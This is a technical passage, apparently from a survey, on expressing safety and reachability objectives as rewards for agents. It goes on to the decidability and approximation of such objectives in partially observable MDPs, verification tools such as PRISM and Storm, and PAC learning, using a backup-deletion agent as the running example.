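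The reason is visible in the same four states. Take any bounded reward and any γ below 1. In one possible environment, the fast route always reaches the target and the agent can never leave the waiting state. The reward has to score the fast route higher there, by some margin ε. Now change the probabilities in two ways:

- Let the agent leave the waiting state, but with such a small probability per step that discounting makes everything afterwards negligible. The slow route's score then changes by less than ε/3.
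- Let the fast route fail, but so rarely that its score falls by less than ε/3.

The fast route still scores higher, although it sometimes fails and the slow route never does. The designer can't prevent this by adjusting the reward, because they had to set it before they knew the probabilities.

### How this fits with the reward hypothesis

Alur and colleagues' result rules out only discount factors below 1, so it is consistent with Bowling and colleagues' proof that a Markov reward exists whenever the designer's preferences satisfy five axioms. Bowling and colleagues allow a discount factor of 1, and with γ = 1 and a sink state, an ordinary Markov reward can express reachability.

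Even a discount factor below 1 can work if the environment is given. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) proves that every finite environment with visible states has a *Blackwell discount factor* below 1. For any γ between that factor and 1, every policy that is optimal for discounted reward also has the best long-run average reward. If the only reward is 1 per step forever once the agent reaches the target, that average is the probability of reaching it, so the policy is also optimal for reachability. In the four-state example, the Blackwell discount factor is the 0.9978 calculated above.

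The proof uses the fact that a policy's discounted value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of two policies are either always equal or equal at only finitely many discount factors. When the agent sees the state, only finitely many policies need comparing, so their ranking stops changing once γ passes some threshold below 1. Below that threshold, raising γ is not always an improvement, because for general rewards the best policy can switch back and forth between two candidates any number of times as γ rises.

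So no single γ suits every environment, although each environment has a suitable one. A designer with a finite list of possible environments can take the largest of their thresholds, as *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does for a finite set of reasoning problems. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) has a similar result for LTL, in which the discount factor and the size of the rewards may depend on the environment. But a transition probability can take infinitely many values, and the corresponding thresholds can come arbitrarily close to 1.

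### Raising the discount factor

If no single γ is enough, the designer can use a sequence of values that approaches 1. Each policy's score then approaches its true probability of success, because γᵏ tends to 1 for every fixed k. The best score also approaches the best probability, because it can never exceed that probability and any policy that comes close to the best probability eventually has a score close to it too. This argument holds even when the agent cannot see the whole state.

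It is hard to know when γ is high enough. Grand-Clément and Petrik give a general upper bound on the Blackwell discount factor, based on the number of states, the size of the rewards and the precision of the probabilities. For the four-state example, with a reward of 1 per step in the target, their bound is within about 7 × 10⁻¹³⁶ of 1. The true threshold is 0.9978, so the bound is useful for proving that an algorithm runs in polynomial time but not for choosing γ. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* adds that most algorithms for learning discounted values become increasingly unstable as γ approaches 1, and that the necessary γ is hard to estimate because it depends on the unknown dynamics.

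With hidden states, a sufficient γ below 1 may not exist even for a known environment, because comparing finitely many policies is no longer enough. In the variant of the backup problem where the agent may check as often as it likes, any γ below 1 reduces the reward for a later success. The agent therefore decides once it is confident enough, which leaves some chance of a mistake. A policy that demands more confidence would succeed more often, so no policy that is optimal for discounted reward is optimal for the original objective. The designer can still get as close to optimal as they like by setting γ close enough to 1.

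### Paying for the long run

Limit-average reward removes the need to choose a γ. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) uses a reward of 1 for every step in a permanent target state and 0 elsewhere. If a run reaches the target after k steps, the average of its first n rewards is (n − k) ÷ n, which tends to 1 as n grows. If the run never reaches the target, the average is 0. The expected average is therefore the probability of reaching the target. In the four-state environment, the slow route scores 1 and the fast route 0.9 for any nonzero q.

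For avoidance, the designer can make the bad states inescapable and give a reward of 1 for every step outside them. The expected average reward then equals the probability of staying safe forever. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) uses an average-reward formulation to find the states from which the agent can almost surely stay safe, which are those whose best expected average is exactly 1. It compares the result with a discounted approximation at several discount factors, including γ = 1, where the usual guarantee of convergence no longer applies.

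The drawback is that the average reward can jump when the policy barely changes. Suppose the agent must press a button to leave the waiting state. A policy that presses it with probability one in a million at each step has an average reward of 1, and a policy that never presses it has an average of 0. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that such jumps can make gradient-based learning inefficient, since it relies on small changes in the policy having small effects. Algorithms that learn average rewards usually need extra assumptions about the environment, such as that the agent can get from any state to any other, which is false if there is a permanent "data lost" state.

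### Rules that must hold infinitely often

Limit-average reward works for reachability because the target is permanent. A rule such as "verify the backups again and again, forever" has no permanent target, and the obvious reward of 1 for each verification fails. Suppose one policy always verifies at every second step. Another takes a single gamble, after which it verifies at every step with probability 0.6 and otherwise can never verify again. The gamble has the higher expected average reward, 0.6 against 0.5, but satisfies the rule in only 60% of runs. Hahn and colleagues give a grid-world example of the same mistake, in which the agent gives up certain success for any gamble with a chance of success above one half.

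They avoid the mistake by changing the environment as well. Each time the run makes progress on the rule, in this case by verifying, it moves with a small probability 1 − ζ to a new target state that it never leaves. A run that verifies infinitely often reaches the target with probability 1, but a run that verifies k times and then stops can also reach it, with probability 1 − ζᵏ, and be wrongly counted as satisfying the rule. With ζ = 0.99 and k = 30, that probability is 26%. For any fixed k, it approaches 0 as ζ approaches 1. When ζ is above some threshold, every policy that maximises the probability of reaching the target also maximises the probability of satisfying the rule.

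That threshold depends on the environment, as it did for γ. It is higher if a run can make progress many times before failing, or if the second-best policy is almost as good as the best. In one test, the agent chose between two chains of states. The first offered progress at every step but ended where no more was possible, and the second offered none until it reached a place where progress continued forever. After 20,000 episodes of 80 steps, Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, still gave both chains the same estimated value when ζ was low. Its estimate for the first chain fell to the true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

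Alur and colleagues left open whether limit-average rewards could express every ω-regular rule without such a parameter. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (Le and colleagues, 2024) proved that they can if the rewards come from a reward machine with finite memory. Rewards that depend only on the current transition are not enough.

Their construction is easiest to follow if the designer knows which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. End components depend only on which transitions are possible, so the designer can work out in advance where the agent could satisfy the rule forever. The reward machine then pays 1 per step in suitable states, however often the agent verifies, so the gamble no longer earns more than the certain policy. (The machine also has to stop the agent from collecting the payment in those states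 without ever verifying.)

Le and colleagues then drop the assumption that the designer knows the possible transitions. Finite memory can still be enough, because a finite environment has finitely many transitions and a machine can record which of them have occurred. But the record may be large. With four states and two actions, there are 32 conceivable transitions, so a machine might have to distinguish more than four billion sets of them. Le and colleagues also show that an agent can learn an optimal policy in the limit by solving a series of discounted problems, but this result doesn't establish how long the agent has to train before its policy is good.

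Other researchers restrict or change the rule. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* covers only *absolute liveness* rules, which no finite stretch of behaviour can break. Its agents learn in one continuous run, without being reset to a starting state. The paper compares its method with two earlier ones, including that of Hahn and colleagues, using 200 random combinations of settings for each method and problem. On many problems the earlier methods failed without resets under every combination, while the new method worked with at least one combination on every problem. The method doesn't apply to avoidance rules such as "never lose the data", because a finite run can break them.

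*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) puts the discount into the logic, so that satisfying a formula later counts for less. If all the discount factors in a formula are the same, a reward machine with discounted rewards can express it exactly. A designer who uses this logic has to accept an objective that favors reaching the goal sooner, in place of one that only requires reaching it eventually.

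### Changing the environment along with the reward

The sink state, the automaton product and the random jump to a new target all modify the environment, and none of them requires the transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues call such a method a *sampling-based reduction*. The learner has only a simulator of the original environment, which it can run but not inspect. The reduction supplies three things:

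- a modified simulator, which works by running the original one
- a new objective for the modified environment
- a rule that turns any policy for the modified environment into a policy for the original

A reduction preserves optimality if every optimal policy for the new problem becomes an optimal policy for the original one, whatever the transition probabilities are. The simplest reduction translates only the objective and keeps the environment and the policies the same.

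With Hahn and colleagues' reduction, every value of ζ works if some policy satisfies the rule with probability 1, so the designer doesn't need to know the probabilities. But the new objective is still reachability, and a learner that discounts it has the same problem as in the four-state environment. Alur and colleagues prove that changing the environment doesn't generally remove this problem if the reduction must also turn nearly optimal policies into nearly optimal ones, a condition that matters for learning from samples.

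### When the agent sees its reward

All these translations assume that giving the agent a reward doesn't change what it knows. This is true when the agent sees the state, because the reward adds no new information. When the state is hidden, a reward received during the run is also an observation. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) notes that, strictly speaking, a POMDP agent's history should include its past rewards, but leaves them out because the designer can always make the reward part of the observation. However, if the original observation did not reveal the reward, adding it creates a different POMDP, in which the agent may be able to do better.

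A single reward on entering a sink is harmless because, like a separate observation for "data lost", it comes too late to be useful. Rewards during the run can give the agent information it can still use. Suppose the designer of the backup agent wants an intact backup to exist for as much of the run as possible, and gives a reward of 1 for every step at which it does. The agent can learn from the first reward whether the backup is intact, so it no longer needs the unreliable check. Under the 1% limit on data loss, a planner that lets the agent see these rewards would find a policy that finishes in 90% of runs and never loses data. Without them, the agent can finish in at most 63% of runs.

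The deployed agent will generally not receive the rewards, since nobody will inspect the backup and give them. A policy that deletes only after a reward would then never delete anything. A policy that had learned to treat the absence of a reward as a sign that the backup is good would delete everything, and would lose data in 10% of runs.

Rewards for entering an end component or for making progress on a rule can leak information in the same way. Bouton and colleagues allow labels that the agent can't observe, and they point out that the agent may not know whether it has reached an end component. If it could see the reward for reaching one, it would learn that it had.

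One way to prevent the leak is to make the reward depend only on the observation, as *Achieving Õ(√T) Regret in Average-Reward POMDPs with Known Observation Models* (2025) does. The agent could then work out the reward itself, so receiving it adds no information. However, a loss that produces no informative observation then adds no penalty. Another way is to replace the reward r(s, a) with its average under the agent's belief, Σₛ b(s) r(s, a), which Toro Icarte and colleagues give as the reward function for the fully visible problem whose states are beliefs. This leaves each policy's expected total reward unchanged and makes the reward depend only on the history and the chosen action, but computing the belief requires a correct model.

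In reinforcement learning, the usual solution is to give the reward to the training algorithm but not to the policy. The algorithm uses the true rewards to adjust the policy between runs, while the policy chooses its actions from observations alone. This fails if the policy is a neural network that takes its previous reward as an input. If such an agent deletes many data sets from one server during training, the first penalty for lost data is evidence that the server's other backups may be corrupt. After deployment the agent receives no penalty, so it keeps deleting.

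## What can be computed when the state is hidden?

Even if a reward expresses the objective exactly, the designer has to find a good policy or prove that none exists. Both are easy when the agent sees the state. The exact maximum probabilities of reaching a target are the smallest numbers x(s), one per state, that certify an upper bound. Linear programming finds them in polynomial time. Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues (2026) note in *Decisiveness for Countable MDPs and Insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* that the lowest probability is as easy to compute as the highest, and that the best policy needs neither memory nor randomness.

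When the state is hidden, the belief can take its place, but an agent may be able to reach infinitely many beliefs, which would give the linear program infinitely many unknowns. This problem can be avoided for some questions but provably not for others.

| Question about the best policy | State visible | State hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Is its probability of reaching the goal above a threshold? | polynomial time | undecidable |
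| Is its probability of avoiding the bad states above a threshold? | polynomial time | undecidable |
| Is its discounted reward above a threshold? | polynomial time | undecidable |
| What is its probability of reaching the goal, to within 0.01? | polynomial time | no algorithm |
| What is its limit-average reward, to within 0.01? | polynomial time | no algorithm |
| What is its probability of avoiding the bad states, to within 0.01? | polynomial time | an algorithm exists |
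| What is its discounted reward, to within 0.01? | polynomial time | an algorithm exists |

Most of the negative results come from Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*.

An algorithm can compute a value to any precision and still be unable to compare it with a threshold. Suppose the threshold and the value are both exactly 0.5. The algorithm can place the value between 0.499 and 0.501, then between 0.4999 and 0.5001, but it can never determine whether the value is above, below or equal to the threshold. A designer who accepts a small margin of error therefore loses little when the objective is avoidance or discounted reward, but a margin doesn't help with reachability.

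### Choosing words for a blind automaton

The undecidability proofs start from the *probabilistic finite automaton*, which reads a word letter by letter and moves at random among finitely many states, with a separate table of transition probabilities for each letter. The *emptiness problem* is to decide whether some word leaves the automaton in an accepting state with probability above a given threshold, such as 1/2. No algorithm solves this problem in general. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) presents three proofs, the oldest of which Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda published in 1969.

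The automaton becomes a POMDP if an agent chooses the letters. Each letter is an action, and an extra action, "stop", moves the run to the goal if the current state is accepting and to a dead end otherwise. Every state produces the same observation, so the agent learns nothing as it acts. A deterministic policy is therefore a word followed by "stop", and it reaches the goal with the probability that the automaton accepts the word. An algorithm that could decide whether some policy reaches the goal with probability above 1/2 would solve the emptiness problem.

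A similar construction works for discounted reward. The agent earns 1 if it stops in an accepting state and −1 if it stops in any other. If the automaton accepts a word of m letters with probability p, the expected discounted reward is γᵐ(2p − 1), which is positive exactly when p is above 1/2, however small γᵐ is.

Avoidance needs one more change, because an agent could avoid a bad state by choosing letters forever. After each letter, let the run end unnoticed with probability 1/2, in a bad state half the time and in a permanently safe state otherwise. Stopping leads to the safe state if the automaton accepts and to the bad state if not. A policy that chooses m letters and then stops avoids the bad state with probability

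½ + (p − ½) ÷ 2ᵐ

This is above 1/2 exactly when p is, and an agent that never stops gets exactly 1/2.

Reachability can be undecidable even for a small, fixed model. Rote constructs an automaton with 11 states and 53 letters for which the emptiness problem with threshold 1/4 is undecidable when only the starting distribution varies. Adding a goal state and a dead-end state gives a POMDP with 13 states and 54 actions. No algorithm can decide, for every starting belief in this POMDP, whether some policy reaches the goal with probability above 1/4.

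### Why no algorithm can approximate reachability

A proof that rules out approximation needs a large gap between the possible answers. Anne Condon and Richard Lipton found such a proof in 1989, and Rote gives it in full. It uses two-counter machines, which are simple computers with finitely many internal states and two counters that they can raise, lower and test for zero. Given enough time, these machines can compute anything an ordinary computer can, so no algorithm can decide whether a given one ever halts.

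The automaton in the proof reads a word that is supposed to record a complete, halting computation. With finite memory it can check nearly everything, including whether the machine starts and ends correctly, but it can't directly check whether a counter has the right value at each step, because the values have no upper limit.

It can test this with coins, though. Suppose the word contains 10 a's and then 22 b's, and the two numbers ought to be equal. The proof describes a contest between two players:

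- "Different" flips a red coin twice for each a and an orange coin twice for each b.
- "Same" flips a blue coin and a green coin once for every letter.

A coin is lucky if every flip comes up heads. "Different" flips the red coin only 20 times, so it is lucky with probability 2⁻²⁰. "Same" flips each of its coins 32 times, so it has a lucky coin with probability at most 2 × 2⁻³², or 2⁻³¹. "Different" is therefore at least 2,048 times as likely to have a lucky coin. If the numbers had been equal, both players would have had the same chance. (The automaton also keeps both counts modulo 12, which exposes any difference that is not a multiple of 12.)

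Lucky coins are extremely rare, but the word can repeat the record as often as necessary. The automaton accepts once every comparison in a single copy of the record favours "Same". It rejects if ten copies favour "Different" in every comparison before that happens. If the record is correct, a copy is equally likely to favour "Same" throughout or "Different" throughout, so the automaton accepts with probability above 0.99 if the word has enough copies. If the record is incorrect, a copy is at least 2,048 times as likely to favour "Different" throughout as "Same" throughout, and the automaton accepts with probability below 0.01.

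If the machine halts, some word has an acceptance probability above 0.99, and if it doesn't, no word gets above 0.01. An algorithm that approximated the best probability of reaching a goal to within 1/3 could tell these cases apart and so decide whether the machine halts. Rote brings the two probabilities as close to 1 and 0 as desired by changing the modulus and the number of rejections required, so no algorithm can guarantee any fixed margin below 1/2. A margin of 1/2 is trivially achievable by always answering 0.5.

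The words in this proof are extremely long. For a computation of m steps, Rote estimates that the automaton needs about 5 × 4^(m²) copies of the record, or about 8 × 10⁶⁰ for ten steps. So even if a planner searches for a very long time without finding a good policy, one may still exist.

The gap doesn't carry over to avoidance. In the avoidance construction, a successful word raises the probability above 1/2 by only (p − ½) ÷ 2ᵐ, which is far too small to detect by approximation when words are this long.

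### Why avoidance and discounted reward are easier

To approximate a value, an algorithm needs lower and upper bounds that converge. With discounting, it can get both by ignoring rewards after the first n steps. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the ignored rewards add at most γⁿ ÷ (1 − γ) to the value. For γ = 0.95, this is below 0.01 after 149 steps. Only finitely many histories have that length, so a computer can in principle examine them all.

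For avoidance, the upper bounds come from solving the problem over a finite number of steps. Let Vₙ be the highest probability of staying safe for n steps. Vₙ never rises as n grows, because staying safe for n + 1 steps requires staying safe for the first n. Bertrand and colleagues prove that, with finitely many actions, Vₙ converges to the highest probability of staying safe forever.

The lower bounds come from finite-state controllers. *The Complexity of POMDPs with Long-run Average Objectives* (Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto, 2019) proves that for every POMDP and every margin, some finite-state controller comes within that margin of the best limit-average reward. The theorem also covers avoidance, because limit-average reward can express the probability of staying safe forever. An algorithm can increase n and try larger controllers until the value of the best one found is close enough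 to Vₙ.

The same theorem applies to reachability, because limit-average reward can express it. Finite-state controllers therefore approach the best probability of reaching a goal from below. The probability of reaching the goal within n steps is another lower bound, which rises with n. The probability that the agent has reached the goal or still might is an upper bound, but it may not fall to the true value, because an agent can postpone a decision indefinitely without ruling out success. No algorithm can always compute upper bounds that converge to the true value, because combining them with the lower bounds would approximate the best probability of reaching the goal, which is impossible.

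This affects which safety questions a verifier can answer. An algorithm can approximate how safe an agent can be, measured as its highest probability of avoiding bad states. To limit the harm any policy could do, a verifier must bound the highest probability of reaching a bad state. If some policy exceeds that bound, a search will eventually find it, but if no such policy exists, no general method is guaranteed to confirm that. A designer who doesn't know which policy the agent will follow needs this confirmation.

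The highest probability of harm for an agent that sees the state is also an upper bound for one that does not, because extra information cannot lower the maximum. A verifier can compute this bound in polynomial time, and in some problems it is enough. In the backup example, the bound of 10% is exact because deleting at once loses the data whenever the backup is corrupt. In other problems, causing the harm depends on knowing the hidden state, and the bound is far too high.

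### Thresholds and finite controllers

Suppose a designer requires the agent to stay safe forever with probability at least 0.99. If the best possible probability is higher than 0.99, some finite-state controller meets the requirement. If it is lower, Vₙ eventually drops below 0.99, which proves that no policy meets the requirement. An algorithm can fail to settle the question only when the best possible probability is exactly 0.99.

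In that case, some policy does achieve 0.99. Bertrand and colleagues point out that avoidance, unlike reachability, always has an optimal policy when there are finitely many actions. But that policy may need unlimited memory. If a finite-state controller were always enough, an algorithm could search the controllers of each size in turn, and the threshold question would be decidable after all.

Trying every controller would be impractically slow. Bertrand and colleagues give a more direct algorithm, which they believe is the first to approximate avoidance in general POMDPs. It finds the sets of states from which some policy is certain to avoid harm, then explores the tree of beliefs. It stops exploring a branch once the belief assigns one of these sets a probability of at least 1 − ε. From there, the agent can act as if the true state were in that set and be wrong with probability at most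 ε.

For example, suppose a server has a hidden fault with probability 1/2, and a faulty server loses the data with probability 1/2 each day. After k days without a loss, the odds of a fault are 1 to 2ᵏ. These odds never reach zero, so the agent is never certain that the data are safe and an exact analysis never finishes. With ε = 1/8, the algorithm stops after three days, when a server that has not lost the data has no fault with probability 8/9. It counts only losses in those three days, which have probability 7/16. The true probability of an eventual loss is 1/2, so the error is 1/16, within the margin.

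In general, the algorithm finishes because a branch cannot stay open indefinitely. If a belief over n states is still open, the states with a belief of at least ε/n together have a probability above 1 − ε, so they can't form a set from which some policy is certain to avoid harm. Whatever the agent does, a path from one of them leads to harm within 2ⁿ steps. If p is the smallest nonzero probability of any transition and its observation, the probability of harm during those steps is at least

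(ε ÷ n) × p^(2ⁿ)

An open branch therefore keeps losing probability until almost nothing is left. However, with five states, p = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the bound on this loss is only 2 × 10⁻³⁵ per 32 steps. The argument proves that the algorithm terminates but gives no reason to expect it to be fast.

### Certain and nearly certain success

An algorithm can still decide whether a policy can reach the goal with probability exactly 1 because, as with shields for hidden states, the answer depends only on which states are possible. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) lists this problem as EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. But no algorithm can decide whether policies can get arbitrarily close to probability 1. For avoidance, the two questions have the same answer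 because an optimal policy always exists.

Asadi and colleagues describe an agent that sees nothing and can only wait or commit. Suppose it starts in a state where committing fails, and each wait moves it with probability 1/2 to a state where committing succeeds. By waiting longer before it commits, the agent can get arbitrarily close to certain success but never reach it, as in the backup problem with unlimited checks.

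Even a policy without memory can succeed here with probability arbitrarily close to 1. If the agent commits with probability ε at each step, it succeeds with probability (1 − ε) ÷ (1 + ε), which is about 98% for ε = 0.01. But at ε = 0 the agent waits forever and always fails, so an algorithm can't use that limit policy to represent the solution. Asadi and colleagues instead give each action a rank k and a probability proportional to εᵏ. Here, waiting has rank 0 and committing has rank 1.

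Ranks let an algorithm check a proposed solution in polynomial time. For a fixed amount of memory, deciding whether policies can get the probability of success arbitrarily close to 1 is therefore NP-complete, as it is for a probability of exactly 1. Deciding whether such a policy can exceed a given threshold, such as 0.9, is still possible but probably harder.

### Sensors that make approximation possible

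The impossibility results concern POMDPs in general, and researchers have found classes of POMDPs for which algorithms can do more. In a *revealing* POMDP, every action has some chance of showing the agent exactly which state it has reached. Formally, each transition that an action can cause has a positive probability of producing a signal that, under that action, occurs only when the agent arrives in that new state.

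*The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie, 2026) gives the example of a sensor that reports either the exact value it monitors or nothing. The backup example is not revealing, because either kind of backup can produce either reading. It would be revealing if every action, including deletion, had a small chance of triggering an audit that established the true state.

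Revelations help because they keep returning the agent to one of finitely many known situations. If each step has at least a 10% chance of a revelation, the probability of going 100 steps without one is at most about 0.003%. *Revelations* (2024), which studied this class earlier, analyses such problems through the sets of possible states instead of the exact beliefs. It also covers a weaker condition, because its proofs rely on the agent repeatedly returning to beliefs with a single possible state.

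An existing exponential-time algorithm approximates the best probability of reaching a goal in a revealing POMDP. Asadi and colleagues extend this to limit-average reward. They find the groups of belief supports in which the agent can remain forever and approximate the best average reward in each group. They then build a new POMDP in which the agent may "commit" whenever it learns the state. Committing leads to a goal with a probability equal to the best average reward the agent could earn by staying in a group containing that state, and to a dead end otherwise. The best probability of reaching the goal in the new POMDP equals the best average reward in the original, so the existing algorithm can approximate both.

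They also prove that exponential time is unavoidable in the worst case, even for a rough approximation. The proof starts with any POMDP where the question is whether an agent can avoid harm with certainty. It makes harm permanent, gives a reward of 1 for every safe step, and adds two possible outcomes to every transition, one that reveals the new state and one that returns the agent to the start and reveals that it has done so. If the agent could avoid harm with certainty in the original POMDP, its best average reward is 1. If it couldn't, the restarts repeatedly expose it to the risk of harm, so harm eventually happens with probability 1 and the average is 0. An algorithm with any fixed error below 1/2 could therefore determine whether the agent can avoid harm with certainty.

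In *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) call a POMDP *posterior-deterministic* if the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. The state of such a POMDP can stay hidden forever, but they prove that an algorithm can approximate, to any precision, the highest probability of reaching a goal.

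The backup example belongs to this class. Checking the backup doesn't change it, and deletion has only one possible outcome for each condition of the backup. Fijalkow and colleagues also list the version of the tiger problem that ends when the agent opens a door, and environments whose rules are fixed but unknown, with a prior distribution over the possible rules. Transitions can be random as long as the old state and the observation together determine the new state.

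Under this condition, each state that the agent considers possible has at most one successor that fits the observation, so the number of possible states can fall but never rise. The automaton in Condon and Lipton's proof does not meet the condition, because it flips coins that the agent never sees. The agent that waits or commits doesn't meet it either, because it can't tell whether waiting has changed the state.

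These classes suggest that a designer can make verification easier by occasionally inspecting the true state, or by logging the outcome of every random event in a form the agent can read.

### Bounds from PRISM and Storm

Verification tools also have to handle problems outside these classes, so they compute bounds and try to narrow them. PRISM computes values only at a grid of points in the space of beliefs. For a belief between grid points, it takes a weighted average of the values at the surrounding points. In a maximisation problem this average is never below the true value, because it is what the agent would achieve if it were told which of those points it was starting from.

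Suppose the agent in the backup example has no checks left, and success means deleting the original if the backup is intact or stopping if it is corrupt. If the agent believes there is a 10% chance that the backup is corrupt, its best choice is to delete, which succeeds with probability 0.9. A grid with points only at 0% and 100% gives an upper bound of 1, because the agent would be certain to succeed at either point. Adding a point at 50%, where the agent succeeds half the time, lowers the bound to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, which is exact.

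If the bounds are too far apart, the user can refine the grid and repeat the analysis, as *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) explains. For ten states that look alike to the agent, halving the grid's steps from 1/10 to 1/20 increases the number of points from 92,378 to about 10 million. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) reports a test in which PRISM, limited to one hour and 32 GB of memory, ran out of time or memory on a 4 × 4 grid world once the steps were finer than 1/11.

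PRISM computes the other bound by evaluating the best policy from the grid calculation. *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs* (2022) describes Storm's more flexible method, which explores beliefs outward from the starting belief and stops after a chosen number. Where it stops, it uses the value of a simple policy that depends only on the latest observation. The agent could follow that policy, so the result is a lower bound on the best value.

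Storm can also compute upper bounds by refining an approximation of the belief space step by step. *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* (2020) presents this as a way to prove that every policy reaches a bad state with at most a given probability. No algorithm can confirm such a bound in every case. When this method succeeds, the proof is sound, but the user cannot know beforehand whether it will succeed.

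### Searching where the bounds disagree

A planner can concentrate on beliefs that a good policy might visit instead of covering the belief space evenly. Ho and colleagues developed HSVI-RP, a search of this kind for undiscounted reachability. It keeps a lower and an upper bound on the probability of success for every belief it has explored. In each trial, it starts from the initial belief, favours actions with a high upper bound, and moves on to a belief where the two bounds are still far apart. It then updates the bounds in reverse order along the path.

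Loops can keep upper bounds too high. Suppose the agent can move back and forth between two beliefs, and both have an upper bound of 1. Each belief's update uses the other's bound, so neither bound ever falls. HSVI-RP periodically resets the upper bounds of the beliefs it has explored to their lower bounds, keeps the upper bounds of the unexplored beliefs bordering them, and recalculates from there. A high bound can then come only from the target or from unexplored beliefs.

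Ho and colleagues prove that the lower bound converges to the best probability if some optimal policy needs only finite memory. The upper bound converges in some problems but not in others, as expected from the undecidability results. They also compared HSVI-RP with other tools on standard benchmarks, with a two-hour limit. The controller search in the table is SAYNT, which combines Storm with a tool that searches for finite-state controllers.

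| Problem | PRISM | Storm, upper bound | Controller search, lower bound | HSVI-RP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, size 4 | 0.21 to 1.0 | 0.984 | 0.928 | 0.928 |
| Grid, size 20 | no result | 1.0 | 0.667 | 0.782 to 0.783 |
| Refuel, size 6 | 0.67 to 0.72 | 0.687 | 0.672 | 0.672 |
| Refuel, size 20 | no result | 0.999 | 0.204 | 0.328 to 0.999 |
| Drone 4-1 | no result | 0.942 | 0.890 | 0.884 to 0.957 |

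HSVI-RP solved the larger grid problem in 33 seconds. On the largest refuelling problem, its bounds are far apart, so the best policy's chance of success could be anywhere from about a third to almost 1. On the drone problem, the other tools give tighter lower and upper bounds, which together narrow the range to between 0.890 and 0.942. Since every bound is sound, a designer can run several tools and keep the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound.

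The experiments also tested whether SARSOP, a widely used solver that can approximate any discounted value, could solve the undiscounted problem with a discount factor γ close to 1. On the refuelling problem of size 6, it finished within the 15-minute time limit only when discounting noticeably changed the answer. The true probability is 0.672. SARSOP gave 0.39 in less than four seconds at γ = 0.99, and 0.63 after 200 seconds at γ = 0.999. At γ = 0.99999, it reached the time limit having only narrowed the value to between 0.20 and 0.98.

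### Finding a controller and checking it

A designer often needs only one policy that is safe enough, and does not have to know how close it is to the best. Checking a given finite-state controller is easy even when the state is hidden. In the Markov chain that the controller and the environment form together, the verifier solves one linear equation for each pair of a world state and a memory state:

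v(x) = 1 if x is in the target set

v(x) = Σᵧ P(x, y) v(y) otherwise

Here P(x, y) is the probability of moving from pair x to pair y. The probability of reaching the target is the smallest non-negative solution. We need the smallest because a pair that only leads back to itself gives the equation v(x) = v(x), which every number satisfies, although the probability of reaching the target from that pair is 0.

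The verifier can track the true state in its calculations even though the agent can't, and the controller's finite memory replaces the unlimited set of histories, so these equations don't need beliefs. They can be solved in time polynomial in the number of pairs of state and controller memory.

Finding a good controller is harder, because it must use the same rule in all states it can't tell apart. PAYNT, the controller-search tool inside SAYNT, starts with all controllers of a given size. According to *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification*, PAYNT first solves a relaxed problem in which the agent may switch between these controllers during a run. If the best solution uses one controller throughout, the search is over. Otherwise, PAYNT refines the relaxed problem and tries again. In a test on a small grid world, adding some memory greatly improved the controller, but further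 memory helped much less, and PAYNT did not finish within an hour for any size above five.

CPLUS, a method from *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026), combines sampling, learning and model checking. It learns a controller before deployment, and a model checker tests each candidate against a limit on the probability of harm. If a candidate fails, the model checker can return a list of failing runs as a counterexample for the learning loop to use. In the backup example with a 1% limit, the one-check plan would fail because of a single path, in which a corrupt backup passes the check. The two-check plan would meet the limit.

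CPLUS may run forever without finding a controller, but any controller it returns has passed the check.

CPLUS concentrates on safety limits mainly because these counterexamples are simple. A finite list of paths may not be enough for a goal with no deadline, so CPLUS requires the agent to reach the goal within a fixed number of steps. A controller that succeeds often enough by the deadline also succeeds often enough without one. But if CPLUS finds no controller for a deadline of 50 steps, there may still be one that needs 60.

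## What can be learned from samples, and how much do model errors matter?

A verifier needs the environment's transition probabilities, which usually must be estimated from data. A learning algorithm that can run the environment or a simulator any number of times, but cannot look up the probabilities, will never determine them exactly. Small errors in the estimates have a limited effect on discounted reward and on the probability of an event before a deadline. Without a deadline, an error too small to detect can make the difference between harm never happening and harm being certain to happen eventually.

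The usual standard for a learning algorithm is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. The user chooses a margin m and a failure probability δ. After some number N of samples, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a policy whose value is within m of the best. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the idea to Valiant's work on classification and credits Strehl, Li and Littman with its first systematic use for sequential decisions.

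N may depend on m, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities. If it did depend on them, the learner would need to know the environment already to tell when to stop (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025, *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*). Many definitions also require N to be polynomial. The learner sees the state in all but the last part of this section.

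### Errors in a discounted model

Let ε be the largest error in a single step, so that the model and the environment never disagree by more than ε about the probability of any set of next states. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model has them right. The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, then bounds the difference between a policy's expected discounted reward in the model and in the environment:

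difference ≤ γε ÷ (1 − γ)²

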